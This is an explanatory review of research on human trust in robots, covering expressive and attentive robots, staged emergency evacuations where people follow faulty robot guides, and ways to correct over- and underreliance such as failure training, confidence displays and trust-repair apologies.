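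The chain of correlations needs replication because each group had only 25 men. If, for example, oxytocin and distrust correlated at .45 with the expressive robot and .10 with the motionless one, only the first correlation would be statistically significant. But a gap that wide between two groups of 25 would arise by chance about one time in five if there were no real difference. A link found in only one group is therefore weak evidence that expressiveness created it. The researchers call their analysis of the chain exploratory and want to repeat the study with women, other cultures and other robots.

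Oxytocin may also have risen because being interrupted is stressful. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* (2020) cites several studies in which oxytocin rose under stress. In the paper's own experiment, oxytocin fell only among people who interacted with PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal, and those with lower levels at the end were keener to meet it again. Both results are consistent with oxytocin tracking discomfort, which people can feel without judging a robot's reliability.

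Prefrontal activity is also ambiguous, since higher activity does not necessarily indicate wariness. In *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, Topoglu (2026) also had people and robots work together on mental and physical tasks. In the mental tasks, prefrontal activity, trust and performance were all higher with the robot that worked properly.

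### Robots that pay attention

Attentive behaviour had the opposite effect in an experiment with a robot dog. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 80 students, 57 of them women, to take turns with the dog searching an outdoor area for ten cubes. Five of the cubes carried symbols that helped to decipher a phrase. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, a Unitree Go2. In its competent version it found the useful cubes, and in its incompetent version it found only one. In its attentive version it also followed the students, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. In its inattentive version it kept its distance and ignored them.

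The students then solved nine visual reasoning puzzles, and the dog stood beside its recommended answer to each before they chose. It was wrong on five of the harder ones. The researchers had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes.

After working with the incompetent dog, students followed its wrong recommendations more often if it had been attentive. Attentiveness made no clear difference with the competent dog. Trust ratings showed the same pattern more strongly. This interaction between attentiveness and competence accounted for about 15 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings and 6 per cent in behaviour.

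A rough estimate from the published statistics, assuming equal groups of 20, is that attentiveness raised rated trust in the incompetent dog by about 2.1 standard deviations and in the competent dog by about 0.5. Manor and colleagues treat trust in the two competent dogs as similar, but a real difference of half a standard deviation would often go undetected with groups of 20. Attentiveness may therefore raise trust in competent robots as well.

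The questionnaire asked about belief in the robot's ability, so the students' answers did not just show that they liked the dog. Some said it seemed sophisticated because it had noticed them. Others sympathised with its mistakes because they had missed cubes too. As one of them put it, "I trusted it not because it's always right". The robot's attentiveness did not make its puzzle answers more accurate, so the additional reliance on wrong answers was harmful, judged by the results. But the stakes were trivial, and Manor and colleagues acknowledge that students might have behaved differently if errors had mattered to them.

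*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* describes a pilot study from late 2025 in which 29 people worked with Misty, a small robot that ran without a hidden operator. Together they had to find out who had taken a missing laboratory robot and where it was. One task was to narrow down 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. The responsive version of Misty used a language model to judge when people seemed frustrated or stuck, then encouraged them and offered help. The neutral version answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences.

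The researchers left out five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed. Among the remaining 24 people, the responsive robot scored 77 out of 100 for trust on a version of Schaefer's scale, and the neutral one scored 59. When the researchers included everyone, the responsive robot's estimated advantage shrank to about 7 points, with an interval from −2 to 16.

*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* reports that the responsive Misty also gave helpful guidance more often, in 84 per cent of exchanges compared with 68 per cent for the neutral version, and contributed its own reasoning three times as often. People may have trusted the responsive robot more because it was more useful. They answered 66 per cent of the task correctly with it and 60 per cent with the neutral one, but with so few participants the true effect could range from 13 points worse to 25 points better.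 A larger study could give both versions the same hints at the same moments and vary only the encouragement.

### Reconciling the results

Human-like features seem to raise the initial trust people report, but their effect on behaviour is less certain. Bainbridge's participants complied more with a robot in the room, and Manor's students copied more wrong answers from an attentive dog, but a human-like look changed little in the drone experiments. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) likewise found no difference between a virtual human and a robot when each led people through a simulated hazardous mission and failed to keep them from a danger. In an emergency, a robot's competence probably does more than its appearance to explain whether people trust it.

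The findings on errors may conflict because the robots made different kinds of errors. Manor's dog failed at its task while behaving sympathetically, which gave people a reason to excuse it. The expressive Pepper behaved like a considerate listener but then interrupted people, contradicting that impression. If so, a friendly manner protects trust when a robot fails despite seeming to try, but doesn't help, or makes matters worse, when the failure is itself unfriendly.

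That is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways that could explain the results equally well. Pepper had worked properly twice before it failed, whereas the incompetent dog performed poorly from the start and came with a warning. One study tested only men and the other mostly women. A direct test would use one robot, make it expressive for half the participants, and have it either give wrong information politely or interrupt people while giving correct information. It would measure reliance by whether people follow advice that has a right answer, before and after the error.

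Such a test would need about 512 participants, each in only one of four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that expressiveness changes the effect of an error by half a standard deviation. That is four times as many as a simple comparison of two robots would need to detect a difference of the same size. Testing the same people before and after the error can reduce the number considerably, provided that a comparison group sees no error, so that researchers can separate the effect of the error from that of time.

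## Testing reliance under danger and high stakes

Almost none of the participants in the experiments described so far were in any danger. Researchers can't expose people to a real fire to see whom they follow, but they can stage an emergency, and those who study robot guides now use much the same procedure to do it.

A robot leads each participant to a room, and on the way it either performs well or makes an obvious mistake that gives the participant a reason to doubt it. In the room, the participant does something unrelated, such as reading an article, so that they don't expect the alarm that follows. When the alarm sounds, the robot offers to lead them one way, while a safe exit they know about lies another way. The experimenter records which way they go, how long they take and, usually, how much they say they trusted the robot.

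### The 2016 experiment in a smoky building

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported the best-known version in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A hidden researcher controlled their robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, participants followed it to a conference room without knowing what the study was about. In some cases, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. Participants then completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

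When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white "arms" towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it.

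The researchers then tested 16 more participants in exploratory conditions to find a failure bad enough to stop people from following the robot. In one condition, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. In another, the robot responded to the emergency by pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even in the dark-room condition, fewer than half left safely the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the project's 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. By that count, 11 of the 16 in the exploratory conditions followed it.

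The groups were small. All 13 people who saw poor guidance followed, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 75 per cent. The experiment also could not detect a modest effect of the earlier mistake, because everyone in the comparison group followed too, and people whose willingness to follow dropped from very high to fairly high would still have followed.

Following the robot may also have been reasonable. Smoke filled the hallway that participants had come in by, so they had some reason to suspect that the fire was there, and the robot was pointing to an exit. When the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the experiment in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), one reader objected that leading people to a meeting room is not an emergency robot's main job, so a robot that fails at it might still work in a fire. The reader wanted both stages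 to be emergencies. The dark room is better evidence of overreliance because people could see that it had no obvious way out, but only a few people were tested with it.

Participants in other experiments were less willing to follow a robot. In the Georgia Tech group's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a staged evacuation in which another team's physical robot sped people up, but only about 12 per cent of them followed it. That test involved a crowd, so people could also follow one another.

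### The 2026 virtual-reality study

Alan Wagner, who had worked on the 2016 experiment, later worked with Colin Holbrook's laboratory at the University of California, Merced, to build a virtual version. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that physical emergencies are difficult and costly to stage, and that they wanted to vary many factors, including the kind of emergency and the robot's appearance.

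*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Participants first meet a real robot in the laboratory, either a humanoid or a less human-like machine. They then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the room and the robot. They walk by sliding their feet in special shoes. The robot shows them round a university building, reminds them that they can go anywhere, and follows them for two minutes while they explore. It also tells them that they can leave by any visible exit, and asks them to choose one and lead the way out. Holbrook's team included these steps so that no participant would later follow the robot just because they thought the simulation required it.

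In a second building, the robot takes two wrong turns and reports that it is confused. Participants rate the robot on a tablet, and the emergency begins seconds later. In the shooting scenario, they hear gunshots and screams, and they see a bystander die and a window shatter beside them. In the fire scenario, smoke spreads quickly and bystanders collapse.

About 300 students took part in an experiment on whether people follow robots in simulated emergencies, according to 홍 (Hong, 2026) in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article on the South Korean news site Insight. A device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke, and a heater blew hot air. When the robot announced an emergency and asked the students to follow it, 59 per cent walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the fire or gunfire. The figure was 69 per cent for the humanoid robot and 49 per cent for the other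 robot. When the robot shut down instead, every student took shelter or got out. *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (Turlock Journal, 2026) also puts the overall figure at nearly three in five. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the results in late 2026.

The percentages are consistent if 59 per cent covers only students whose robot kept working, since it is midway between the figures for the two robots. The 2023 design had three groups, one for each working robot and one for the shutdown. If the researchers divided 300 students equally among the groups, about 100 met each working robot, and the 95 per cent interval for the 20-point gap would run from about 7 to 33 points. Appearance therefore seems to have mattered more here than in the drone-strike simulation, where the most and least human-like robots were less than three points apart. But the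 humanoid may also have looked more capable.

The result also depends on what counts as following the robot. In the 2023 design, the robot first advises people to hide from the shooter, even though there are exits nearby, and only later leads them towards a distant exit close to the gunfire. Someone could reasonably hide and then refuse to go any further. Hong describes students walking towards the danger, which suggests that the 59 per cent excludes people who only hid. UC Merced's *How I AI* mentions a different measure from the same laboratory. In one study, over half of participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay.

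The robots also gave bad directions by design. The 59 per cent estimates how many students will follow a robot that is leading them the wrong way, and does not measure how often a real guide would give bad directions.

### Disbelief, obedience and the missing comparison

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the 2016 researchers raised several objections to their own result. Participants may have known they were in no real danger. They may also have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

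The 2016 experiment also had no group without a robot, so it could not show where people would have gone on their own. The shutdown group in the 2026 study largely provides that comparison. In the 2023 design, the robot says "There is an emergency, I will power down" and then does nothing. If about 100 students were in that group and all of them sought safety, the share who would head into danger without directions is probably below 3 per cent, and the robot's directions account for nearly all of the 59 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the robot's announcement confirmed that the emergency was real and that no more help was coming. With only an alarm, some students might have stayed where they were, since people often don't leave a building when a fire alarm sounds.

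The shutdown group only partly answers the objection that nobody felt endangered. Its members understood what the emergency called for, found somewhere safe and made the effort to go there, so those who followed the robot were probably not lost or indifferent. But people also take cover in video games, where they expect no injury, so taking shelter doesn't show that participants felt endangered.

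The shutdown group can't show whether volunteers followed the robot out of trust or obedience. A volunteer who trusts the robot and one who wants to please the researchers will both follow it when it says "follow me." If it shuts down, both will head for an exit, since even the obedient volunteer no longer has anyone to obey.

The practice in the first building is better evidence that participants were not just obeying, because they went off on their own there and no one objected. The robot also said that its software was separate from the program that chose the buildings and events, so following the robot was not the same as following the script. Yet the same robot had explained the study to them and told them where to go for much of the session. Another of Schneier's readers made a similar point about the 2016 experiment, suggesting that the robot had stood in for the person who told participants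 to follow it.

Some of this obedience would probably occur in a real fire, because a robot that a building's owners have installed as an emergency guide has their authority. Such authorities do give wrong instructions. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, evacuees were told over the public address system to return to their desks. But the assumption that a university would never let its volunteers get hurt would not carry over, and someone who follows a robot into smoke for that reason might well refuse to do so in an ordinary office block.

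Some designers have concluded that robots should not lead evacuations. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust and legal liability among the reasons for robots to keep out of evacuees' way. Keeping robots out of the way also gives up the benefit of a guide that works. Exit signs can't redirect people around a blocked stairwell. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. If most people will follow a robot, a reliable one could get them moving sooner.

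### Comparing virtual and physical evacuations

Wagner argued in 2021 that researchers can't assume people in a laboratory will behave as they would in an emergency, and that physical experiments should support the results of simulations. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a study that recreated an earlier physical experiment in virtual reality and compared the two. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before they collected the data. In both experiments, participants followed a robot to a location and began reading an article. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit although familiar exits were nearby.

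Exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot corresponded closely between the virtual and real settings. Models built from the virtual data also predicted people's paths through the real building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres.

This is good evidence that a headset does not by itself change whom people follow, but its strength depends on the number of participants. If 70 per cent followed the robot in each setting and there were 30 people in each, the true rates could differ by 23 points in either direction. Both settings were also staged, so if participants in the physical building were obeying the experimenter, participants in a faithful virtual copy would do the same. The comparison also covers only an alarm during a quiet reading task, not a shooting, which no researcher could stage convincingly in a real building without terrifying people.

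It is also unclear how realistic a simulation has to be. In *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making*, Zhang, Paes and colleagues (2025) note that immersive virtual reality is expensive and that few researchers have compared it systematically with cheaper, non-immersive versions. They compared the two in a simulated fire evacuation. If the cheaper version produces the same results in robot studies, researchers could afford the larger groups of participants that most of these questions need.

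### Whether danger itself raises reliance

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that their robot had become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. This would explain why errors had discouraged people from using robots in the simulations but not in the smoky building. However, the experiments also differed in other ways. In the virtual maze, participants decided before each round whether to use a robot, while in the building they opened a door and found the robot already pointing the way. Its physical presence may also have made it harder to refuse.

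Some experiments have varied the stakes directly. The 2017 maze experiments by Robinette and colleagues also examined how risky the situation was and how motivated the evacuee was. UC San Diego's *How risk averse are humans when interacting with robots* describes an online game from the pandemic in which players, mostly science and engineering students, collected groceries for a delivery service. They chose among three routes to the milk aisle that took between five and 20 minutes and carried different risks of meeting people with COVID. The experimenter therefore knows exactly how much risk each player accepted to save time. But players face no danger themselves, so the game shows how people weigh a described danger, not how they act when frightened.

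A meta-analysis by McKenna et al. (2024) sorted the ways in which people are vulnerable to a robot into four categories and tested whether vulnerability changed how strongly other factors affected trust. A model that compared the categories found no significant difference. A second model, which estimated the effect in each category separately, was significant, and McKenna et al. concluded that improving a robot's performance builds trust best when people are unsure how reliable it will be. But the second model tests only whether the effects differ from zero. It would also be significant if every category had the same nonzero effect, so it is weak evidence that vulnerability changes the effects.

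The evidence therefore shows that many people follow a faulty robot in a staged emergency, but not that they follow it because of the emergency. A direct test would keep the building, the robot and its earlier mistakes the same, and vary only what happens at the end. Half the participants would hear an alarm and see smoke. For the other half, the robot would calmly announce that the session was over and offer to show them out by the same unfamiliar exit. If 70 per cent followed it in the emergency condition and 50 per cent in the calm one, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, seven times as many as saw the robot perform badly in 2016.

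Asking each person to choose several times would give a more precise estimate of reliance than a single choice. In *Red or blue door*, 75 people worked through a virtual maze that simulated a military search, and could follow or ignore a drone's advice in a series of rooms. Repeated choices are less suitable for an evacuation study because the emergency surprises each participant only once.

### Attention, time pressure, company and responsibility

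According to Hong, the UC Merced researchers think that extreme stress narrows what people see and consider. But stress alone evidently does not stop people from noticing exits, because everyone in the shutdown group faced the same simulated danger and found safety. If attention is the cause, the robot must be holding it. Eye tracking can test this, and the 2023 design includes measures of how long people look at the robot and at exit signs. Followers who never looked at the sign probably missed it, but those who looked at it and walked on must have had another reason for following the robot.

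Time pressure may lead people to follow whoever offers a plan. Someone who knows no other way out would be right to do so, but for someone who does know one, time pressure makes following a poor guide more dangerous. Suppose the familiar exit has a 90 per cent chance of being clear and the robot's exit has an 80 per cent chance, independently of each other. A person with time to turn back and try the second exit will escape 98 per cent of the time, whichever they try first. A person with time for only one attempt will escape 90 per cent of the time through the familiar exit and 80 per cent through the robot's, so following the robot doubles their risk of being trapped. An evaluator could vary how fast the smoke spreads and see whether people become more or less selective about following the robot when they have less time.

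The UC Merced researchers also suggest that stress makes people want to rely on others, which becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Students were more likely to follow the robot into danger if they had liked it beforehand, and more of them followed the humanoid. This is consistent with research on real emergencies. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites Kuligowski's finding that people rarely panic and tend to form and follow crowds in a calm, orderly way. But the students who liked the robot may also have been the most eager to help with the study, so the link with liking doesn't rule out obedience as an explanation.

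Researchers can test whether people will follow a robot rather than a crowd by having the two go in different directions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which a crowd of animated characters moved one way while a robot directed participants another way. Participants were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained its directions. Wagner describes another online experiment in which a crowd ran left while the robot offered an exit on the right. More people followed a robot that went with them than robots stationed along the route that directed them from one to the next. This could be because people prefer to be accompanied, or because staying behind one robot is easier than finding the next.

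The last proposed mechanism is that people feel less responsible for the outcome. Holbrook, quoted by UC Merced, wants to understand "when people feel they're no longer personally responsible because the robot is 'in charge'". Telling people that they are responsible is not enough to prevent overreliance. In the drone-strike study, the robot told participants that the decisions were theirs, and they still reversed more than half of the identifications it disagreed with. The reminder may have reduced reversals, but the study had no comparison group without it. An evacuation experiment could include both groups. It could also put an injured bystander in some participants' care, which would make them responsible for someone else without exposing them to more danger.

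### Staging an emergency ethically

A simulated emergency can do more harm if it is more convincing. Wagner and colleagues warn that participants who panic could be at risk, but that an unconvincing emergency produces data of uncertain value. Holbrook's team planned to raise the stakes further with full-body suits that electrically stimulate muscles and nerves, so that a simulated injury would hurt.

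Researchers should screen out anyone the experience could seriously harm, such as people with asthma if there will be artificial smoke, or people who have survived a real shooting. Screening questions can reveal that an emergency is planned, so researchers should place them in a longer health questionnaire. If the excluded people would have reacted most strongly, the results will describe a calmer group than the occupants of a real building.

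Warning participants about a possible emergency makes their consent better informed but reduces the surprise. The Georgia Tech volunteers did not know the true purpose of the study. In the 2023 design, assistants told participants that a program would select events that could happen on a campus, from classes to social activities, "potentially including life-threatening emergencies". This warning is more honest, and several uneventful minutes in the first building restore some of the surprise. Participants also need a simple way to stop at any moment. Researchers should report those who stop as a separate group, because counting them as refusing to follow the robot would make overreliance look rarer than it was.

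Researchers should begin the debriefing by asking participants whether they believed in the danger, noticed the other exit and felt free to use it, because participants may change their account of why they followed the robot once they learn it was set up to mislead them. Researchers can then explain the deception and say that most people in the experiment also followed the robot. They should also tell participants that real alarms still deserve a response, since someone who has just learned that one alarm was fake may be slower to leave at the next.

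A control group without a robot matters ethically as well as scientifically, because it is hard to justify frightening people for an ambiguous result. In 2022, Wagner and colleagues mentioned such a control only as a possibility. Each of the following groups would isolate a different explanation.

| Comparison group | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Alarm but no robot | Where people go without guidance |
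| A lit sign gives the robot's directions | Whether people follow any official direction |
| A person gives the robot's directions | Whether people follow robots more than humans |
| The robot gives its directions with no alarm | Whether danger raises reliance |
| The robot gives its directions after the study seems to be over | How much of the following is obedience to the experimenter |

Few laboratories could recruit enough people for all five groups. The group with no robot should take priority, because without it researchers can't tell how many people the robot misled. If they suspect that participants are acting out of obedience, the last group is the most useful one to add. Students can serve in both groups, but emergency crews need separate tests. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Hansol Rheem of how people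 train and perform with a robot teammate when they are anxious and short of time. Drills are also easier to justify for trained crews than for students, because staged emergencies are already part of the crews' work.

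## Correcting too much or too little reliance

When tests show that people rely on a system too much, the easiest response is to warn them not to trust it blindly. A warning may make them less willing to follow the system, but it doesn't help them recognise when the system is wrong.

The earlier example of 100 disagreements, in which the system was right in 60, shows the difference. The second row below assumes a warning that makes people switch to the system's answer less often but leaves them no better at telling good advice from bad. In the signal detection model, this is a moderate shift of half a unit on the z scale. The third row assumes a remedy that halves how often people accept wrong advice and changes nothing else.

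| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 61 |
| General warning | 34 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 58 |
| Help in spotting wrong advice | 45 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 73 |

People make more mistakes with the warning, but an investigator who counted only the cases where the advice was wrong would call it a success. The warning would still be worth giving if accepting wrong advice did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

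### Letting trainees meet failures

People easily forget a warning that a machine might fail if the machine then works every time. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failure. In the experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. A scripted aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the others, it failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback to make sure they knew.

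In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then stayed silent about the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 per cent missed that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in training. The percentages imply eight of ten students and two of 11, so they are imprecise, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little.

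When the aid missed another fault later in the test, only 22 per cent of the warned-only group overlooked it. Experiencing a single real failure seems to have reduced their over-reliance on the aid, which the warning had not done.

The benefit was narrow, however. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Their training had included silent failures but no false diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory in which trainees who had experienced false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. Trainees therefore need to experience every kind of failure that matters. For a robot guide, that might mean both a wrong turn and a blocked exit that it doesn't report.

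Checking a diagnosis does not always stop people from following a false one. A fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to disprove it.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The spacecraft results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because practice with one kind of failure made one kind of error much rarer but left another as common as before.

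Failure training can also cause underreliance. The trained students looked up information about a third more often while the aid was silent (19 requests a minute compared with 14), and in a busy control room that attention has to come from other tasks. The aid missed one fault in five during training. If a real aid misses one in 1,000, trainees who generalise from the exercise will check it far too often. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed. They found that failures changed people's later behaviour more than trouble-free use did, which increases the risk of underreliance. Trainers should tell people the real failure rate and explain that the exercise exaggerates it.

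### Showing the system's confidence in each case

If a robot's accuracy varies, people need to know when it is likely to be wrong. The robot in the earlier example is right 95 per cent of the time in clear air, where it makes three quarters of its decisions, and 55 per cent of the time in smoke. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time in both conditions will score 85 per cent by always following it. If a display shows the robot's low confidence in smoke and the person uses their own judgment there, they will score about 89 per cent.

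McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continually updated display of a decision aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with the aid, which used a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis may make things worse. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest also saw the display.

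Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This evidence is unusually relevant because the participants were experts at a task close to their real work, and the outcome was loss of control rather than a trust rating. But with 15 pilots in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large benefits or harms.

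A confidence display helps only if the confidence it shows is accurate. If a robot were right 55 per cent of the time in smoke but reported 95 per cent confidence there, the display would persuade people to follow it when they shouldn't. Before a display is installed, an evaluator should collect the cases in which the system reports, say, 90 per cent confidence and check that it is right in about 90 per cent of them. This check is especially important for a robot run by an AI model that states its confidence in words, because the fluency of a statement may have little to do with its accuracy.

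Reading a display also takes attention. Desai's team found in 2013 that a robot's confidence display changed how operators shared control with it but not how much they trusted it, so the retest should measure what people do.

### Making people think before they accept advice

People who see advice before forming their own view may check only whether it looks plausible. Designers often add explanations to help, but these work only if people examine the reasons. Otherwise, an explanation may just make the system look competent. In the 2026 experiments on deliberately misleading explanations, people trusted the explanations more on hard tasks, where they most needed to notice the error.

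A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice and makes people think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared three of them with simple explanations in an online experiment. The 199 participants tried to make meals lower in carbohydrates with simulated AI advice. One forcing function had people decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, the forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly more than the explanations did.

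However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A manager who chose a display by user preference could therefore pick the one that protects users least. The designs also mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

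In a fire, a compulsory pause could kill someone, so people have to do the thinking earlier. For example, staff could be asked to choose their own way out when they enter a building, as airlines ask passengers to find the nearest exit before take-off. They would then have a plan to compare with the robot's directions. No experiment described here has tested this, and it could backfire if people cling to their plan after the robot has correctly detected that the route is blocked. A retest must therefore include both bad advice and good advice that contradicts people's first answer.

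Explanations are more useful when people can check them faster than they could solve the problem themselves. For example, a robot that reports a blocked stairwell can show the crew a photograph, which they can judge in a second or two. If it instead gave them a paragraph about how it reached its conclusion, they would also have to trust the paragraph.

### Prompting people when their reliance looks wrong

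A system can also warn people only when their behaviour suggests a mistake. In Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, choosing between its automatic inspection and doing the work by hand. The weather affected how reliable the automatic inspection was. The method estimated whether the person or the drone would probably do better, and if someone kept relying on the drone when it was the worse choice, a cue prompted them to reconsider. These simple cues significantly improved the choices of people who had been trusting the drone too much.

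Prompts that warn people about overreliance, like any other alarm, become less effective when many of them are false. Suppose people overrely in 50 of 1,000 decisions, and the software detects 80 per cent of those cases but also prompts people in 10 per cent of the rest. It will produce 40 justified prompts and 95 unjustified ones. About 70 per cent of the prompts will therefore be unjustified, and many people will learn to dismiss them without reading them.

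The method also requires the system to detect when it is likely to be wrong. If it can, handing the decision back to the person may be simpler than offering advice and then prompting them not to follow it. A prompt makes more sense when the person may have information the system lacks and could have a good reason for continuing.

### Giving people grounds to rely more

Showing people a system's overall error count may not be enough to correct underreliance. In the 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, most students still ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had. A more useful track record would compare the person and the machine on the same cases and separate the conditions in which each does better. People could then see where to rely on the machine without having to concede that it is better at everything.

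Personal experience is a poor substitute for such a record. If a robot is right 85 per cent of the time, a person is right 70 per cent, and their errors are independent, both must judge about 120 of the same cases to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A fire crew that trains with a robot ten times a year will not learn from those drills alone that the robot is more accurate than they are.

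People who have seen an error may also need to know why it happened. Dzindolet's group found in 2003 that students relied more on an aid when they knew why it might err, even when this was unwarranted, so the content of the explanation matters. If a crew learns that a robot's depth camera fails on glass doors, it can watch the robot near glass and rely on it elsewhere. Telling the crew only that there was "a sensor problem" would be just as reassuring but wouldn't help it predict the next error.

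Some people reject a machine because using it means giving up all control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports an experiment in which people forecast students' test scores and chose whether to use an imperfect statistical model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by a few points. People who could adjust the forecasts also performed better, because they used the model more.

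Letting people adjust a robot's answers can make good answers worse, so designers should allow only changes that do little harm. A crew could safely shorten a robot's estimate of how long a stairwell will stay usable, but lengthening it would be dangerous. This remedy doesn't suit choices that people can't adjust by degrees, such as which of two exits to take.

### What a robot says after an error, and when

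Researchers usually compare four kinds of trust repair: an apology, a denial of responsibility, an explanation, and a promise to do better. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) found that when a robot attempts a repair can matter as much as what it says. A robot made a mistake while guiding 319 people through a simulated office, and an emergency followed. Apologies, promises and additional reasons to trust the robot could each restore people's willingness to follow it if the robot offered them when it next asked for trust, but they failed if it offered them straight after the mistake.

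People may have forgotten the earlier message by the time they had to choose, or it may have influenced them only when they had a decision to apply it to. The result is useful to designers but also worrying, because a robot could be most persuasive in the few seconds when a frightened person has no time to check what it says.

Trust repair is less effective after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with a robot co-worker that failed people several times. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises eventually worked about equally well, while denials were consistently the least effective.

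*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, the 2025 study with a four-legged robot on construction-style tasks, measured whether the robot could repair trust after failing by combining a sad face, an apology and a request for a second chance.

| Average trust, out of 100 | After success | After failure | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
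| Delivering materials | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

All 30 students received the apology, so the study can't show how much trust would have recovered without it. Some of the trust may have returned because time had passed, or because students could tell the apology was meant to restore it and answered accordingly.

After the first apology, students seem to have regained their liking for the robot sooner than their confidence in its abilities. On the individual questions, ratings of its friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence and consistency rose only to the low 60s. Some students with negative attitudes to robots said that on a noisy building site they would prefer immediate corrective action to an apology. In the first task, average trust among the five most negative students fell further after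 the apology, though five people are too few to support a general conclusion.

After the first failure, 90 per cent of the students said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, compared with 63 per cent after the second. The robot had succeeded once and failed once in each task, so its success rate had not worsened. By Laplace's rule, its estimated chance of success next time was a half after both failures. Students may have excused the first failure as bad luck and taken the second as evidence that the robot was unreliable.

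### Restoring trust that a system has not earned

Average trust in the robot in that study rose by about eight points after it apologized, although it was no more reliable than before. Unless people had underestimated the robot, the apology made their trust less accurate. With a dangerous machine, raising trust without fixing the fault could expose people to the same harm again.

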